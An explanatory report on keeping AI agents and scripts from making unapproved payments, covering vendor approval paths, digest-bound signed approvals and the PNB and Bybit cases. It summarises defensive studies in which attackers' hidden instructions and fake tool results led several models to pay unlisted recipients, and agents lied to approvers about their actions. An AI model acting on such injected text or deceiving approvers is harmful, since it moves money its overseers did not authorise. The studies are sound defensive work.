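AI agents can have the same flaw, such as when they check a web page and act on it after it has changed. The survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark of 66 tasks on which combining rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged tools cut the rate of such flaws from 12% to 8%. A company should therefore not rely on the agent to notice that a payment has changed. The release service can prevent this particular race however the agent behaves.

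### Sending the instruction to the bank

Rolling back a database transaction does not undo a message already sent to the bank. Suppose the service sends the instruction before committing the transaction, and the company's server crashes after the bank accepts it. When the server restarts, the database has discarded the unfinished transaction, so the payment appears unreleased and its approvals unused. The service releases it again, and the supplier receives 80,000 pounds in total.

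The release check commits before anything is sent to the bank and leaves the instruction in a queue. A separate part of the release service takes the instruction from the queue, commits a record that it is about to send it, and then contacts the bank. A crash can leave an instruction unsent, which delays the supplier's money. After restarting, the service must check with the bank before resending, because its record doesn't show whether the first message got through.

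Nandi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *TrustBound*, built a payment service on this principle and tested it against a simulated payment provider. In eight test cases, the test program that retried or repeated requests the most sent 24 requests, but the service sent the provider exactly eight payment commands. They also ran 864 combinations of event order, lost replies, abandoned commands and database restarts. The service reached a definite outcome in 768 and correctly reported the other 96 as unresolved.

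The tests with several programs running at once revealed a race condition in the service itself. Replies from the provider could arrive out of order, which left conflicting records of the same payment. Making the service finish each query and the resulting update before starting the next removed the conflict in every case tested. These results come from a simulator, so they do not show how a real bank would behave after a lost message.

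When a company suspects fraud, pausing an agent stops its new requests, but Nandi and colleagues point out that a payment already with the provider can still complete minutes later. The company also has to stop the queue, then check every instruction it has already sent.

### Why only the release service may hold the bank credential

The bank acts on any properly authenticated instruction within its limits, so anyone who holds the credential that moves money can make a payment without going through the release check. A copy of that credential in an old payroll script, on a developer's laptop or in an agent's configuration file is therefore a bypass path.

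Better records do not solve this problem. Nandi and colleagues compared two payment histories that gave an auditor identical reports, although one included a payment made outside the service. Any auditing method that used only those reports would have produced the same result for both. Signing the reports would not have helped, because a signature shows who made a report but not what that person left out. A company can find such a payment by comparing its records with the bank's statement, but only after the money has gone.

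An agent should be able to request a payment but not make one. The reference defence in *Approve What, Exactly?* (Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) uses a gateway that the agent cannot reach and that executes only the stored call the approver saw. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) extends the restriction to agents and tools that a system creates while it runs. These agents and tools start without credentials and can receive access only from outside the model.

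When a company moves the credential into the release service, it should replace the credential rather than copy it. Existing copies then stop working, and the jobs that used them fail, which identifies those jobs. People who can read the service's secrets or change its code can still make payments, so they belong to the same trust domain as the service. The company should require a second person to approve changes to that code, just as it should for changes to the approval rules. Employees who can pay through the bank's website can also bypass the service, and only the bank's own approval rule can control those payments.

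### Tests of an independent check

Gong and colleagues compared three arrangements in a software prototype. In the first, an agent could execute financial actions directly. In the second, the orchestration layer, the software that runs the agent and passes on its tool calls, made common checks before each action. In the third, a separate control plane checked the action and issued a signed, single-use permission tied to its exact details. The component responsible for executing the action then verified the permission independently.

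The researchers wrote eight valid cases and 36 attack cases, which repeated nine types of attack in treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. The direct agent let through all 36 attacks, the orchestration layer let through 20 and the independent control plane let through none. All three accepted all eight valid cases, so the control plane did not block the attacks by refusing everything.

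The orchestration layer did stop actions that lacked an approval. It also stopped excessive amounts, disallowed assets and expired authority. Its 20 failures came from five types of attack:

- relying on an outdated policy
- following malicious instructions hidden in material the agent had read
- changing the recipient after the check
- changing the payment network after the check
- using the same permission twice

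Changing the recipient is the same kind of attack as editing the account number in the race above. So a layer that correctly checks for an approval can still let the wrong payment through, because it does not control what happens after the check.

The numbers don't measure how often real systems fail. The prototype called no live AI model, and the researchers chose which protections each arrangement had. For example, they gave the orchestration layer no way to detect a change made after its check, so it was bound to miss every such change. Each type of attack had the same result in all four fields, so the 36 cases amount to nine pass-or-fail tests of the design, and the orchestration layer failed five. The control plane's zero failures also follow largely from its design, and show only that the code did what the researchers intended on these cases. They did not test simultaneous requests,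 stolen keys, collusion or a compromised control plane, any of which could defeat a real control plane.

For *APort Vault*, Uchibeke (2026) ran a public contest in which people tried to trick a payment agent at a simulated bank, then replayed their 4,371 attacks against 14 current models. In the three settings that allowed payments only to listed recipients, models acting alone paid someone not on the list in 140 of 76,842 trials, or about 0.18%. When fixed code checked every transfer before execution, this happened in none of 69,297 trials, 25,370 of which still included a permitted payment.

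One group of attacks shows why the check should read stored records rather than the agent's conversation. The attackers typed a fake tool result stating that the system had already verified the recipient. When Uchibeke replayed these conversations in full, seven of the 14 models responded with at least one forbidden payment, for a total of 111. The independent check stopped all such payments because it compared the recipient with the list and ignored the conversation.

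Some of the trials were repeated attempts within the same session, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent trials would be. A single contest session produced 67 of the 140 forbidden payments. Allowing for this, Uchibeke puts the upper bound on the checked system's failure rate at 0.38% per session. He works for the company whose specification the check implements. His results support moving the final decision out of the model, but because he tested a list of permitted recipients rather than approvals from people, they do not show whether a release service counts approvals correctly.

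## API paths that skip the human approver

Some payment products let a program send money through the API without a person approving the payment, and the vendors document this as intended behaviour. Companies that build their own release service decide which payments its approval check covers, while those that buy payment software inherit the vendor's decision.

### What the vendors' documentation shows

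An endpoint is an address to which a program sends one kind of command. Mercury's *Send Money* describes two endpoints for paying suppliers. The direct-send endpoint submits a payment immediately, without running the company's approval rules. The request endpoint holds the payment until a person approves it in Mercury's dashboard. International wires can use only the request endpoint, so a program cannot send one without a person's approval.

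Direct send relies on an IP allowlist, a list of internet addresses from which Mercury accepts the command, instead of approval. Mercury's *API Token Security Policies* says the list is meant to protect the account if someone leaks or steals an API token, Mercury's term for an API key. A thief who has the token cannot use it without access to a listed address. However, the list restricts only where a command comes from. If a script on a listed server adds a zero to a 40,000-dollar invoice, Mercury receives a properly authenticated command for 400,000 dollars from an approved address. By default, Mercury also rejects a payment that repeats the amount, recipient, account and payment method of another within 24 hours. This stops a script from paying the same invoice twice in an afternoon, but not from paying the wrong amount.

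A payment sent through Mercury's request endpoint needs approval from someone who has permission to send money and did not create the API token. Mercury's pages seem to differ on how a customer's own rules affect this approval. According to *Send Money*, approval rules and the separation-of-duties setting do not change who can approve, but *Request to send money* describes approval "based on your organization's approval policies". A company that requires two approvers for large payments should therefore test whether one approval releases a large payment sent through the API.

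The token determines which endpoints a program can use. Mercury's *Getting Started* explains that a read-and-write token can start payments without an administrator's approval and can manage recipients. A program with such a token may be able to change a supplier's bank details and then pay the new account. A custom token limited to requesting payments can do neither. A company can ensure that a person approves every API payment by issuing only these limited tokens and controlling who can create new ones.

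If only one person at a company can send money, that person cannot approve requests made with their own token, so Mercury suggests either adding a colleague or sending domestic payments directly. No second person reviews payments sent directly.

Mambu Payments, formerly Numeral, is software for creating and tracking bank payments. Its *Payment approvals* describes a flag that a program can set when it creates a payment to have it approved automatically. If the flag is off, the payment waits, and the company's rules can require several approvals from named users or roles. But a program with an API key can always approve a waiting payment, whether or not a rule applies. The documentation does not specify whether one such approval satisfies a rule that requires two people. Until a company has tested this, it should assume that anyone who obtains a key can release a payment.

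Stripe, a payment processor, can require approval for more actions by AI agents than by ordinary scripts. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* lists actions that can require approval regardless of who starts them, including refunds, new administrators and changes to bank accounts. Payouts, outbound payments, outbound transfers and currency conversions can require approval only if a program starts them with a key that its creator has tagged as belonging to an AI agent. A nightly script with an ordinary key can therefore send a $40,000 outbound payment without review, even if Stripe would hold the same payment from an agent.

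The approval rules also don't apply to an agent that holds an untagged key. Stripe's *API keys* explains that tagged keys have the same authentication and permissions as other restricted keys and differ only in the approval rules. The person creating the key decides whether to tag it. Stripe also issues secret keys, and its *Restricted API keys* warns that any person, agent or system holding one can do anything in the account.

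Modern Treasury lets a company use a payment's source as a condition in its approval rules. Sources include the API, manual entry, bulk import and sweeps (automatic transfers between accounts). A company can use this condition to require review of every API payment, but it could also omit them by accident. One of Modern Treasury's examples is a rule for payments created manually in the dashboard. A company with only that rule would not review any payment created by a program.

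Other vendors do provide for human approval of API payments. *Approval Rules*, from the American payables software company Routable, explains that the system finds the required approvers and adds them to each payment created through the API. Revolut's *Payment drafts* says that a program can create and edit drafts, but a person must send them from Revolut's app, where the company's approval process applies. *Payment Approvals*, from the British payments company Modulr, describes an optional step in which people use a web portal to approve payments created by programs. In 2024, Revolut also documented an endpoint that makes transfers without a draft, so a customer should check whether its approval rules cover that endpoint too.

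| Route | Do the company's approval rules run? | Who approves | Other control | Documentation as of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury, direct send | No | Nobody | IP allowlist and 24-hour duplicate check | November 2026 |
| Mercury, request to send | Pages differ | A user with permission to send money who did not create the token | 24-hour duplicate check, which the program can skip | November 2026 |
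| Mambu Payments, automatic-approval flag on | No | Nobody | None described | June 2026 |
| Mambu Payments, flag off | Yes | The users named in the rule, or any API key | None described | June 2026 |
| Stripe payout or outbound payment, agent-tagged key | Yes, by default | A designated reviewer other than the requester | Key permissions | November 2026 |
| Stripe payout or outbound payment, any other key | No | Nobody | Key permissions, unless it is a secret key, and optional limits on where the key works | November 2026 |
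| Modern Treasury, payment created through the API | If the rule's conditions match | The reviewers named in the rule | None described | June 2026 |
| Revolut, payment draft | Yes, once a person sends the draft | A designated approver in the app | A person must send the draft | July 2026 |
| Routable, payable created through the API | Yes | The approvers in the company's settings | None described | March 2026 |
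| Modulr, payment created through the API | Only if the company turns the step on | A user with approval permission | None described | May 2026 |

Vendors can change any of this without much notice, so a company should record the date of the documentation it relied on and check again after major updates. It should also test its own account, because settings and subscription plans can make the account behave differently from the documentation.

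### Routes beyond the main API

Many companies pay in bulk by uploading a file. Modern Treasury treats bulk import and the API as separate sources, so a rule that names only the API misses uploaded files. A rule that names no source covers all of them, probably including any that the vendor adds later. The company also needs to find out whether a limit applies to each payment in a file or to the file's total, because a maker can get around a per-payment limit by splitting a large sum into smaller payments within one file.

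Scheduled jobs run with stored credentials, usually when nobody is watching. Mercury suggests using one to pay many recipients, and the job's token determines whether anyone approves those payments. Credentials can keep working after a job is forgotten. Mercury deletes tokens that nobody has used for 45 days and reduces a token's permissions if its full access goes unused for that long. Stripe may limit a key that has not been used to create a transfer or payout, or to change a payout destination, for over 180 days. These measures restrict unused access, but a job that pays suppliers every night keeps its access.

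An ERP (enterprise resource planning) system, which combines a company's accounting, purchasing and other records, may start its approval workflow when a user presses "Submit" on a form. A supplier bill created through the API or by a file import may not start that workflow, and an integration may be able to create the bill with its status already set to "approved". Products and versions differ, so a company should check the vendor's current documentation and create a test bill by each method to see whether the system requires someone to approve it.

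A company may also have a second way to instruct its bank, or several accounts with different settings. Aritma, whose software connects accounting systems with Scandinavian banks, sets the approval method by account, not by payment. A payment from one account can therefore wait for a signature in the accounting system while an identical payment from another goes straight to the bank. Aritma's documentation lists this among common points of confusion. A company that tests only one account could miss a route that skips the approver on another.

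### Administrators who can switch the rule off

Stripe lets administrators deactivate or delete approval rules at any time, including the default rules for agents. Its list of actions that can require approval includes inviting a new administrator but not changing an approval rule. According to Wise's *How do I set up an approval rule*, selecting "No approval" removes the requirement for an individual team member. Vivid Money, a European provider of business accounts, lets companies turn a rule off and back on, according to its help page *Can I customize payment approvals*.

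Vivid Money and Modern Treasury apply a changed approval rule only to payments created after the change. This stops an administrator from weakening the rule for payments already waiting. But a payment created while the rule is off will not need approval even after the rule is turned back on. If an administrator turned the rule off for five minutes, somebody reviewing the settings at the end of the day would see it turned on.

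Stripe and Modern Treasury log rule changes, which helps only if somebody other than the administrator reads the log. A company can alert the finance director whenever a rule changes, but a payment may leave before she sees the alert. Requiring a second administrator to confirm the change, as Mercury's optional setting does, prevents one administrator from changing a rule alone. If the product has no such setting, a second authoriser at the bank can protect large payments.

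### The Punjab National Bank case

Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned Indian bank, disclosed in February 2018 that it had detected almost $1.8 billion of fraud at a Mumbai branch. The case involved a channel that could commit the bank's money without going through its main system, although it predates AI agents and did not involve an API.

The alleged fraud used letters of undertaking, in which one bank guarantees a customer's loan from another bank. Punjab National Bank sent these guarantees over SWIFT, the network banks use to exchange payment instructions and other messages. The lending bank relied on the message, so a single message could make Punjab National Bank liable for millions of dollars.

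The Hindu's *Loose ends and unanswered questions of the PNB scam* (2018) explained that a bank normally first sets the customer's credit limit in its core banking system, the software that keeps its main records, which then triggers the SWIFT message. Firstpost's *PNB fraud* (2018), a Reuters report, said that Punjab National Bank had not linked the two systems, so employees had to copy SWIFT activity into the core system by hand. According to investigators, Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager at one of the bank's branches, sent guarantees for companies linked to the jeweller Nirav Modi and did not record them.

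SWIFT had its own maker-checker step, in which one user sent a message and another reviewed it. Reuters, citing court documents and interviews with executives, reported that Shetty had passwords that let him both send and review messages, as did a junior colleague in at least some cases. A stricter approval rule in the core system would not have helped, because the messages never passed through that system.

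The bank's first complaint covered eight guarantees worth about 44 million dollars, but the amounts grew as it investigated. *Order Below Exhibit No. 517* (2025), from the Court of Special Judge (CBI), Greater Mumbai, gives the prosecution's total as 1,214 guarantees, issued between 2011 and 2017 and worth about 3.73 billion dollars. They allegedly had no approved credit limit, no full cash deposit as security and no entry in the core system. *The Punjab National Bank Fraud in India* (2018), from the Singapore research institute ISAS, described loans that borrowers repeatedly rolled over. Each renewal needed another guarantee, which may partly explain why the prosecution's total is so much larger than the bank's estimate of its exposure.

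India's central bank said it had confidentially warned banks about possible misuse of SWIFT at least three times since August 2016 (Reserve Bank of India, 2018). In one warning, issued after a similar fraud at another state-owned bank, it advised banks to consider linking SWIFT to their core systems and requiring a third level of authorisation for large transactions, according to the Mumbai court order. A former deputy governor said the central bank had not required the link because many banks' systems were incompatible with SWIFT, according to The National's *How India's biggest bank fraud was discovered*. Banks without the link had to compare SWIFT messages with their internal records every day. The National also reported that discovering the fraud a year earlier would have reduced the total by about 800 million dollars.

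That daily comparison could have exposed an unrecorded guarantee within a day if someone other than Shetty had done the comparison using SWIFT's own list of messages. Checking the core system alone would not have exposed the guarantee. One of the bank's external auditors told Reuters that auditors could not have detected off-the-books transactions.

Other banks had left similar gaps. Eastern Mirror's *PSBs to link SWIFT with Core Banking Solution by April 30* (2018) reported that all state-owned banks would have to link the two systems within weeks. Punjab National Bank was fined 20 million rupees (about $290,000 at the time) for not following directions on SWIFT controls from the Reserve Bank of India (2019), which had already penalised 36 other banks over such directions.

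Modi's lawyer denied the criminal allegations in 2018, and Solicitors Journal's *Bank of India v Firestar Diamond FZE* noted in June 2026 that "no fraud has been proved". Deccan Chronicle's *Nirav Modi Extradition on Hold Until Legal Proceedings Conclude* (2026) reported in July that his extradition from Britain was still on hold pending legal proceedings there. In September 2025, the Mumbai court discharged a former executive director whom prosecutors had accused of failing to act on the central bank's warnings. The prosecution accepted that he had not been involved in issuing the guarantees.

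### When an unapproved API path is reasonable

Companies sometimes have good reasons, such as high volume, to let programs pay without a new approval. If a marketplace pays 5,000 sellers a day and a reviewer needs 30 seconds for each payment, the reviews take about 42 hours a day, which is more than five people's full working time.

One person can approve a whole batch of payments, so high volume does not always rule out approval. In an example from Revolut, a company's system reads its payroll data, creates any missing payees and submits a payment draft for approval. An approver can compare the total with last month's and examine new payees or unusually large payments. This works for payroll because the payments can wait for review, but it does not suit a service that promises sellers their money within seconds.

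For instant payments, a company can replace individual approval with a limit on the possible loss. It can keep a separate account for the payouts and require two people to approve a daily transfer of 50,000 pounds into it. The company can then lose no more than the account's balance to a faulty script or stolen key, provided the account has no overdraft or automatic top-up and the key has no access to the company's other accounts. Mercury, for example, has an endpoint that moves money between a customer's own accounts, and a program with access to it might refill the payout account without approval.

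The company may also have approved the payment before it reached the payment software. Mercury suggests sending payments automatically once someone approves a bill in the company's accounts payable system. Asking the same person to approve the same bill again may only delay the payment.

Aritma offers a version with a stronger check, in which one or two people sign a group of payments in the accounting system with BankID or a similar electronic identity. Aritma then sends the payments to the bank, and nobody has to approve them again in the online bank. Aritma calls these payments "pre-approved", and warns that its partners sometimes think the term means that nobody needs to approve them.

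Aritma's other setting sends payments straight to the bank without a signature in the accounting system. The customer may then have to approve them in the online bank, or the bank may accept them automatically. If the company expects the bank to ask for approval and the bank assumes the company has already given it, a payment can go out without anyone approving it. The company therefore has to know where payments from each account are approved.

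Skipping a further approval is reasonable only if the earlier approval covers the payment that the program sends. Like the release service, the payment job should use the payee, account and amount from the approved bill, not the supplier's current record. It should stop the payment if any of these details has changed since approval.

The company should also let only the approval system record approvals and give the job read-only access to them, so that the job cannot create its own evidence of approval. If the job's credential can still pay bills that nobody approved, the company should put a release check between the job and the bank or accept the risk up to a fixed limit.

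### Listing every route to the money

A list of the company's payment software will probably be incomplete, because people forget old integrations and may not think of a bank website or repair tool as payment software. The list can be long. Rediff's *PNB fraud* (2018) cited technology experts who put the number of processes from outside suppliers at 68 to 169 per bank, most of them not integrated with the core banking system. A furniture company will have far fewer, but it can use the same method:

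1. List every place that holds money or can create a debt, including bank accounts, payment-provider balances, company cards and credit lines. Ask each provider for every user, API key and channel that can send money or commit the company to pay.
2. For each credential, record its owner, its permissions, where the company stores it and when a program last used it. Stripe shows a log of requests for each key. If nobody can identify a key's owner, investigate the key before disabling it, because a legitimate job may depend on it.
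3. Record every way to create a payment, including screens, API endpoints, file imports, scheduled jobs, ERP integrations, agents and repair tools. Include ways to change a payee's bank details.
4. List everyone who can change the controls by editing an approval rule, creating an API key, adding an address to an allowlist or changing the code that sends payments. Include the software vendor's support staff if they have such access.
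5. For each route, write down which approval rules run, who approves and what else limits the payment. Check the vendor's current documentation, then confirm the result with a test payment in the vendor's test environment or a very small real one.
6. Close routes that the company does not need. Send the others through an approval where possible, for example by replacing a Mercury read-and-write token with one that can only request payments. An agent that only answers questions about payments needs no permission to make them, and Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, advises giving Claude a read-only key for Stripe.
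7. If a route must stay open without approval, limit its payees, amounts and available balance. Restrict where its key works, and name a person who is responsible for it.
8. Every day, compare each provider's own record of outgoing payments with the payments that the company approved or expressly exempted. A payment that matches neither may have come through a route missing from the list.

The company should repeat the exercise when it opens an account, adds an integration or gives an agent a new tool. The person doing the daily comparison should get the statement directly from the bank and should not be able to make payments or edit the approval records.

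## Tying each approval to the exact payment

Even if every route to the bank requires an approval, the company has to decide what that approval covers. Many systems store a line such as "finance manager approved payment 1042". The number identifies a database record, but not what the record contained when the manager read it. If somebody then changes the payee's account, the approval still applies to payment 1042, so it authorises a payment to the new account.

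Software can cancel a payment's approvals whenever someone edits it, but this works only if every route for editing payments cancels them. A repair tool that writes directly to the database could leave the old approvals in place. If each approval instead records the payee, account, amount, currency, date and expiry, it stops matching the payment as soon as one of these details changes, whichever program changed it.

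### Which details an approval should cover

*Provable Compliance*, a 2026 white paper by Blackburn, Hines and colleagues at the American company ChainIT, lists the details that a payment digest should cover. *Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (Syed, Khan and Akrama, 2026) gives a similar list for cryptocurrency. Both are proposals, and neither tests which details matter most. A company can judge each detail by asking what could go wrong if the digest left it out.

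| Detail | What could happen if the approval leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Paying account | The money comes out of the account reserved for wages |
| Payee and payee's account | The money goes to somebody else |
| Amount and currency | 40,000 yen becomes 40,000 pounds |
| Payment date | A payment due in December leaves in October |
| Payment method and maximum fee | The payment goes by a dearer method, or one that is harder to reverse |
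| Invoice reference | The approval covers a different debt |
| Expiry | The approval still works after a dispute with the supplier begins |
| Unique number | The same approval releases an identical payment next month |

An approval can also cover too many details. If it covers an internal note, correcting a spelling mistake in the note sends the payment back to both approvers. The company can leave out details that don't affect who gets paid, how much, when, from where or for what.

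European payment rules already apply part of this idea when a customer authorises a remote payment. According to Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill's summary in *Approve What, Exactly?*, the code produced by the customer's approval must be linked to the amount and payee, the customer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code. Syed and colleagues point out that this requirement, known as dynamic linking, does not by itself provide single use.

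### From payment details to a signed approval

The system can tie an approval to a payment in six steps:

1. Write the payment's details in one fixed form.
2. Compute the payment digest from that form.
3. Show the approver a view built from the same details.
4. Have the approver's device sign the digest.
5. At release, recompute the digest from the details that will go to the bank, and refuse if it differs from the signed one.
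6. Mark the approval as used.

The fixed form matters because "40,000.00" and "40000" are the same amount but produce different digests. The company might write every amount as a whole number of pence, every currency as a three-letter code and every date as year, month and day, with named fields in a set order. Without the names to separate the fields, account 1234 followed by amount 5600 would give the same digits as account 12345 followed by amount 600, so two different payments would share a digest.

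Programs written in different languages can compute different digests for the same decimal amount. In a Microsoft design that Kodathala and colleagues tested, three of five sample decimals would have produced a different digest in a checker written in another language. The mismatch blocks the action, so nothing unapproved goes through, but it would also hold up legitimate payments. Expressing amounts in whole pence avoids the problem.

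Systems commonly compute the digest with SHA-256, a public formula that turns text of any length into 64 characters. Changing one digit of the account number produces a completely different digest, and there is no known practical way to find two payments with the same one.

Anyone who has the payment's details can compute the digest, so a signature is needed to show who approved the payment. The approver's phone or security key holds a private key that signs the digest, and the release service checks the signature with the matching public key. Unsigned digests would catch edits to a payment, but not a database administrator who inserts false approvals. To forge a signed approval, the administrator would need an approver's private key or a way to register his own key under an approver's name. Registering an approver's key should therefore require a second person, as should resetting an approver's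 password.

The release service should compute the payment's digest itself. If it accepts a digest from the program requesting release, a compromised program can send the approved digest with a different payment. In the design by Syed and colleagues, each signer computes the digest from the transaction it is about to sign. In tests with synthetic requests, their prototype refused all 1,200 invalid requests and accepted all 3,000 valid ones. It handled no real transactions.

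When the researchers compromised the component that certifies the customer's instruction, malicious requests passed the matching check. A matching digest shows only that the payment has not changed since approval, so the check cannot detect a payment that was never genuine.

### When the account changes between two approvals

In this example, the £40,000 payment for timber needs two of three approvers, and the clerk who entered it does not count toward the two. The digests are invented and shortened to four characters.

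| Time | Event | Current digest | Approvals counted by payment number | Approvals counted by digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | The clerk submits the payment | 7c1e | 0 | 0 |
| 09:20 | The finance manager approves | 7c1e | 1 | 1 |
| 11:05 | A thief using the clerk's login changes the payee's account | b905 | 1 | 0 |
| 14:30 | The treasurer approves | b905 | 2 | 1 |
| 14:31 | The release service checks the payment | b905 | 2, so the thief receives 40,000 pounds | 1, so the service refuses |

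The treasurer made a mistake by approving the new account without checking it with the supplier. A rule that needs two approvals should still protect the payment when one approver makes a mistake. It fails to do so if the system counts approvals by payment number, because the finance manager's approval of the correct account then counts towards a payment to the new account, which she never saw. Counting approvals by digest requires two people to approve the same details.

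The system should now request the finance manager's approval again and show her that the account changed at 11:05. If she also accepts the new account without calling the supplier, both approvals match and the thief gets the money, because the digest only ensures that both approvers considered the same payment.

If someone restores the original account instead, the digest returns to 7c1e and her first approval becomes valid again. This is reasonable because she approved those details. A company that wants every edit to cancel earlier approvals can include a version number in the digest and increase it with each edit.

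### Expiry and single use

An expiry time limits how long an approval can be used. If the approvals for the timber payment expire at the end of its due date, nobody can use them a month later, after the company has returned the timber. But an expiry, like a pause, cannot stop an instruction that the company has already sent. Syed and colleagues note that in cryptocurrency, too, a signature that has left the signer may remain usable after the approval behind it expires.

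Making each approval single-use prevents a replay, in which someone reuses an old approval to release a second payment. The digest alone won't stop this if the two payments are identical. Each approval therefore needs a unique number, which the release service marks as used when it releases the payment.

That record should also survive a database restore. If the company restores a morning backup after an afternoon crash, approvals used at noon will appear unused. Before releasing any payments, the company should compare the restored records with the bank's list of payments.

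Approving each repeat payment separately may not be worth the effort. In Kodathala and colleagues' design, an approver can instead sign a standing permission that fixes the recipient and account but lets the amount vary up to a limit. The permission also has an expiry, a maximum number of uses and a maximum total. The researchers simulated an attacker trying to use such a permission for a new recipient. The permission cut the attack's success rate from 20% to zero when the simulated approver read the main fields, but raised it from 30% to 70% when the approver often approved without reading, because one careless approval also covered later actions.

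### How much re-checking and single use prevented in one benchmark

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured the effects of re-checking and single use separately. The study concerns AI agents that run operating-system commands, not agents that make payments. In the system tested, a gate decides whether to allow an action, and a separate program carries it out. Jing wrote 313 test cases, 31 of which involved changing an action after approval or misusing the approval.

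An early version of the system checked a digest of what the agent said it would do, but not of the file that would run, so an attacker could get approval for one file and swap in another. When the executing program re-checked the file's exact bytes just before running it, the system blocked 28 of 31 post-approval attacks (90.3%), up from 19 (61.3%). In a separate live test of seven kinds of tampering, two kinds deleted a decoy file before the fix and none did afterwards.

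An early version also accepted some approvals more than once, blocking 77.8% of replays. Making approvals single-use raised this to 100%. The decision records looked normal, and Jing found the fault only by replaying a used approval, so a payment company should test for it the same way.

The headline result is much larger, but it comes from different cases. Jing tried 117 disguised commands, such as ones that wrote a forbidden file path in an unusual way. Of these, 98.3% succeeded with no controls and 7.7% with all of them. Re-checking the file's bytes had no effect on these cases. A simple rule-based gate accounted for most of the fall, reducing the success rate to 43.6%, and further controls reduced it to 30.8%. The operating system's sandbox, which restricts where a program can write, accounted for the rest, about a quarter of the total reduction.

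The full system also refused 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. All six refusals came from the sandbox, which allowed the agent to write in fewer places than the gate did. An approved payment can fail in the same way if the company's limit is 50,000 pounds and its bank's limit is 40,000.

Jing, an independent researcher, designed both the system and its tests and reported the results in a preprint that no one else has replicated. All the tests ran on one Windows computer. With only 31 post-approval cases, each one changes the result by about three percentage points. The 7.7% figure relies partly on a model of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant commands in the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) took effect, but they were not the five the model had predicted, so the close match between the two rates supports the 7.7% figure less than it seems to. The re-checking result is easier to trust because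 the comparison changed only that control and the mechanism explains the improvement.

### Whether agent software binds its approvals

Developers often build agents on ready-made software, called a runtime, that can pause an agent until someone approves its next action. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes, testing nine and reading the code of the tenth.

In eight cases, the researchers could measure whether an approval was tied to the action that followed. It was fully tied in three: OpenAI's Agents SDK, the approval gate in Microsoft's AutoGen, and the Python kit for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. It was partly tied in Google's ADK, where someone who could write to its stored sessions could still change the action. In the other four (LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and an approval feature of CrewAI), another program or stored record could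 change what ran after approval. An earlier report had listed this fault in Agno up to version 3.0.9, but the researchers reproduced it in 3.1.3, the latest version they tested.

In five runtimes, an approval counted as used only within the current run, so restoring an earlier state and resuming made the approved action happen twice, as with the restored database above. The researchers concluded from the code and documentation that no runtime produces a signed approval that an outsider could verify.

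These results describe the runtimes' standard approval features, which a careful developer can strengthen. A company using one of these runtimes for payments still needs the release service to do its own check.

The researchers also tested Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in which a user signs a mandate that sets out what an agent may buy. AP2 rejected every attempt to change a payment outside its mandate. It stores the amount as a single whole number and identifies the payee by a fixed identifier, not by name. But the sample screen supplied with AP2 showed a name chosen by the merchant, so two different payees could look the same. A budget for several purchases limited total spending only if the developer kept a running sum.

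MCP lets a tool ask the user a question through a form. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and 10,000 to another produced identical forms, and both payments went through after the user accepted. The MCP kit had passed the audit because the action could not change after approval, but the user could not tell from the form which payment they were approving. According to MCP's specification, developers should use a different mode for sensitive requests.

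### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than 1.4 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Bybit kept the money in a wallet that required at least three signatures for each transaction, and the thieves obtained three genuine ones. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs how they obtained them.

Bybit's signers used a web page run by Safe, an outside company, to review and sign transactions. The attackers had altered the page's code, but the page still worked normally for everyone except Bybit. When a Bybit signer approved a routine transfer, the page sent a different transaction to the signing device. That transaction replaced the program controlling the wallet with the attackers' own, and they emptied the wallet.

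CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* reports that Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last and believed he was approving a routine transfer. Bybit said the attack "masked the signing interface", according to Schneier on Security's *North Korean Hackers Steal $1.5B in Cryptocurrency* (2025).

The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025) reported that an interim investigation by the security firm Sygnia had traced the altered code to a Safe developer's computer. DL News reported that a second firm, Verichains, had reached the same conclusion. The FBI (2025) attributed the theft to North Korea.

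Each signature was tied to the exact transaction that ran, and the blockchain correctly counted enough signatures to approve it. But the signers were reading an altered page that did not show them that transaction. Raising the threshold from three signatures to five would have meant that two more people read the same page.

Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* reports the view that the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on their signing devices. Rivas and colleagues agree, but show that checking would have been hard. The screens of common wallets display both the real and the substituted transaction mostly as long strings of code. The clearest difference was the type of operation, and Bybit had legitimately signed a transaction of that type in January. A careful expert might have noticed the substitution, but a control is weak if it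 depends on every signer reading code correctly.

The altered page also paired each new signature with the original transaction details before sending both to Safe's server. The signature didn't match those details, so recomputing the digest would have exposed the mismatch. Safe added such a check after the theft. The check would have made the attack harder, but the attackers could have submitted the substituted transaction openly and kept disguising it on the signers' screens.

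Rivas and colleagues suggest two stronger protections. Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that could only make transfers. That wallet would have had no operation for replacing its own program, and it could have shown each transfer in readable terms. Bybit could also have run a separate service to check each transaction against a list of permitted ones. The check would have to happen before the last signature, because anyone who holds enough signatures can submit the transaction.

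The furniture company faces the same risk if a thief controls the server that displays its payments for approval. For large payments, a second authoriser can use the bank's own app, which shows the payee and amount as the bank received them.

### Building the approver's view from the payment

An AI agent can mislead an approver without altering any software if the approval request contains only the agent's description. To prevent this, Kodathala and colleagues' gateway creates its approval card from the action itself. The card shows every recipient and marks the agent's explanation as untrusted. The gateway runs only the action the approver saw.

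The researchers first tested attacks that happen after approval, such as changing the recipient or reusing an old approval. Four such attacks succeeded in every trial when the approval covered only a session. None of the four succeeded against the gateway.

The researchers next had the agent lie about what it was doing, using 609 task-and-attack combinations from a public benchmark. When a simulated approver saw only the agent's description, 54% of attacks succeeded. With the card, 3% did, all of them through actions that the rules allowed without approval. This simulated approver compared every detail on the card with the task, which no person does reliably. When the researchers simulated an approver who believed the agent's explanation, 54% of attacks succeeded even with the card. Removing the explanation cut that to 5%.

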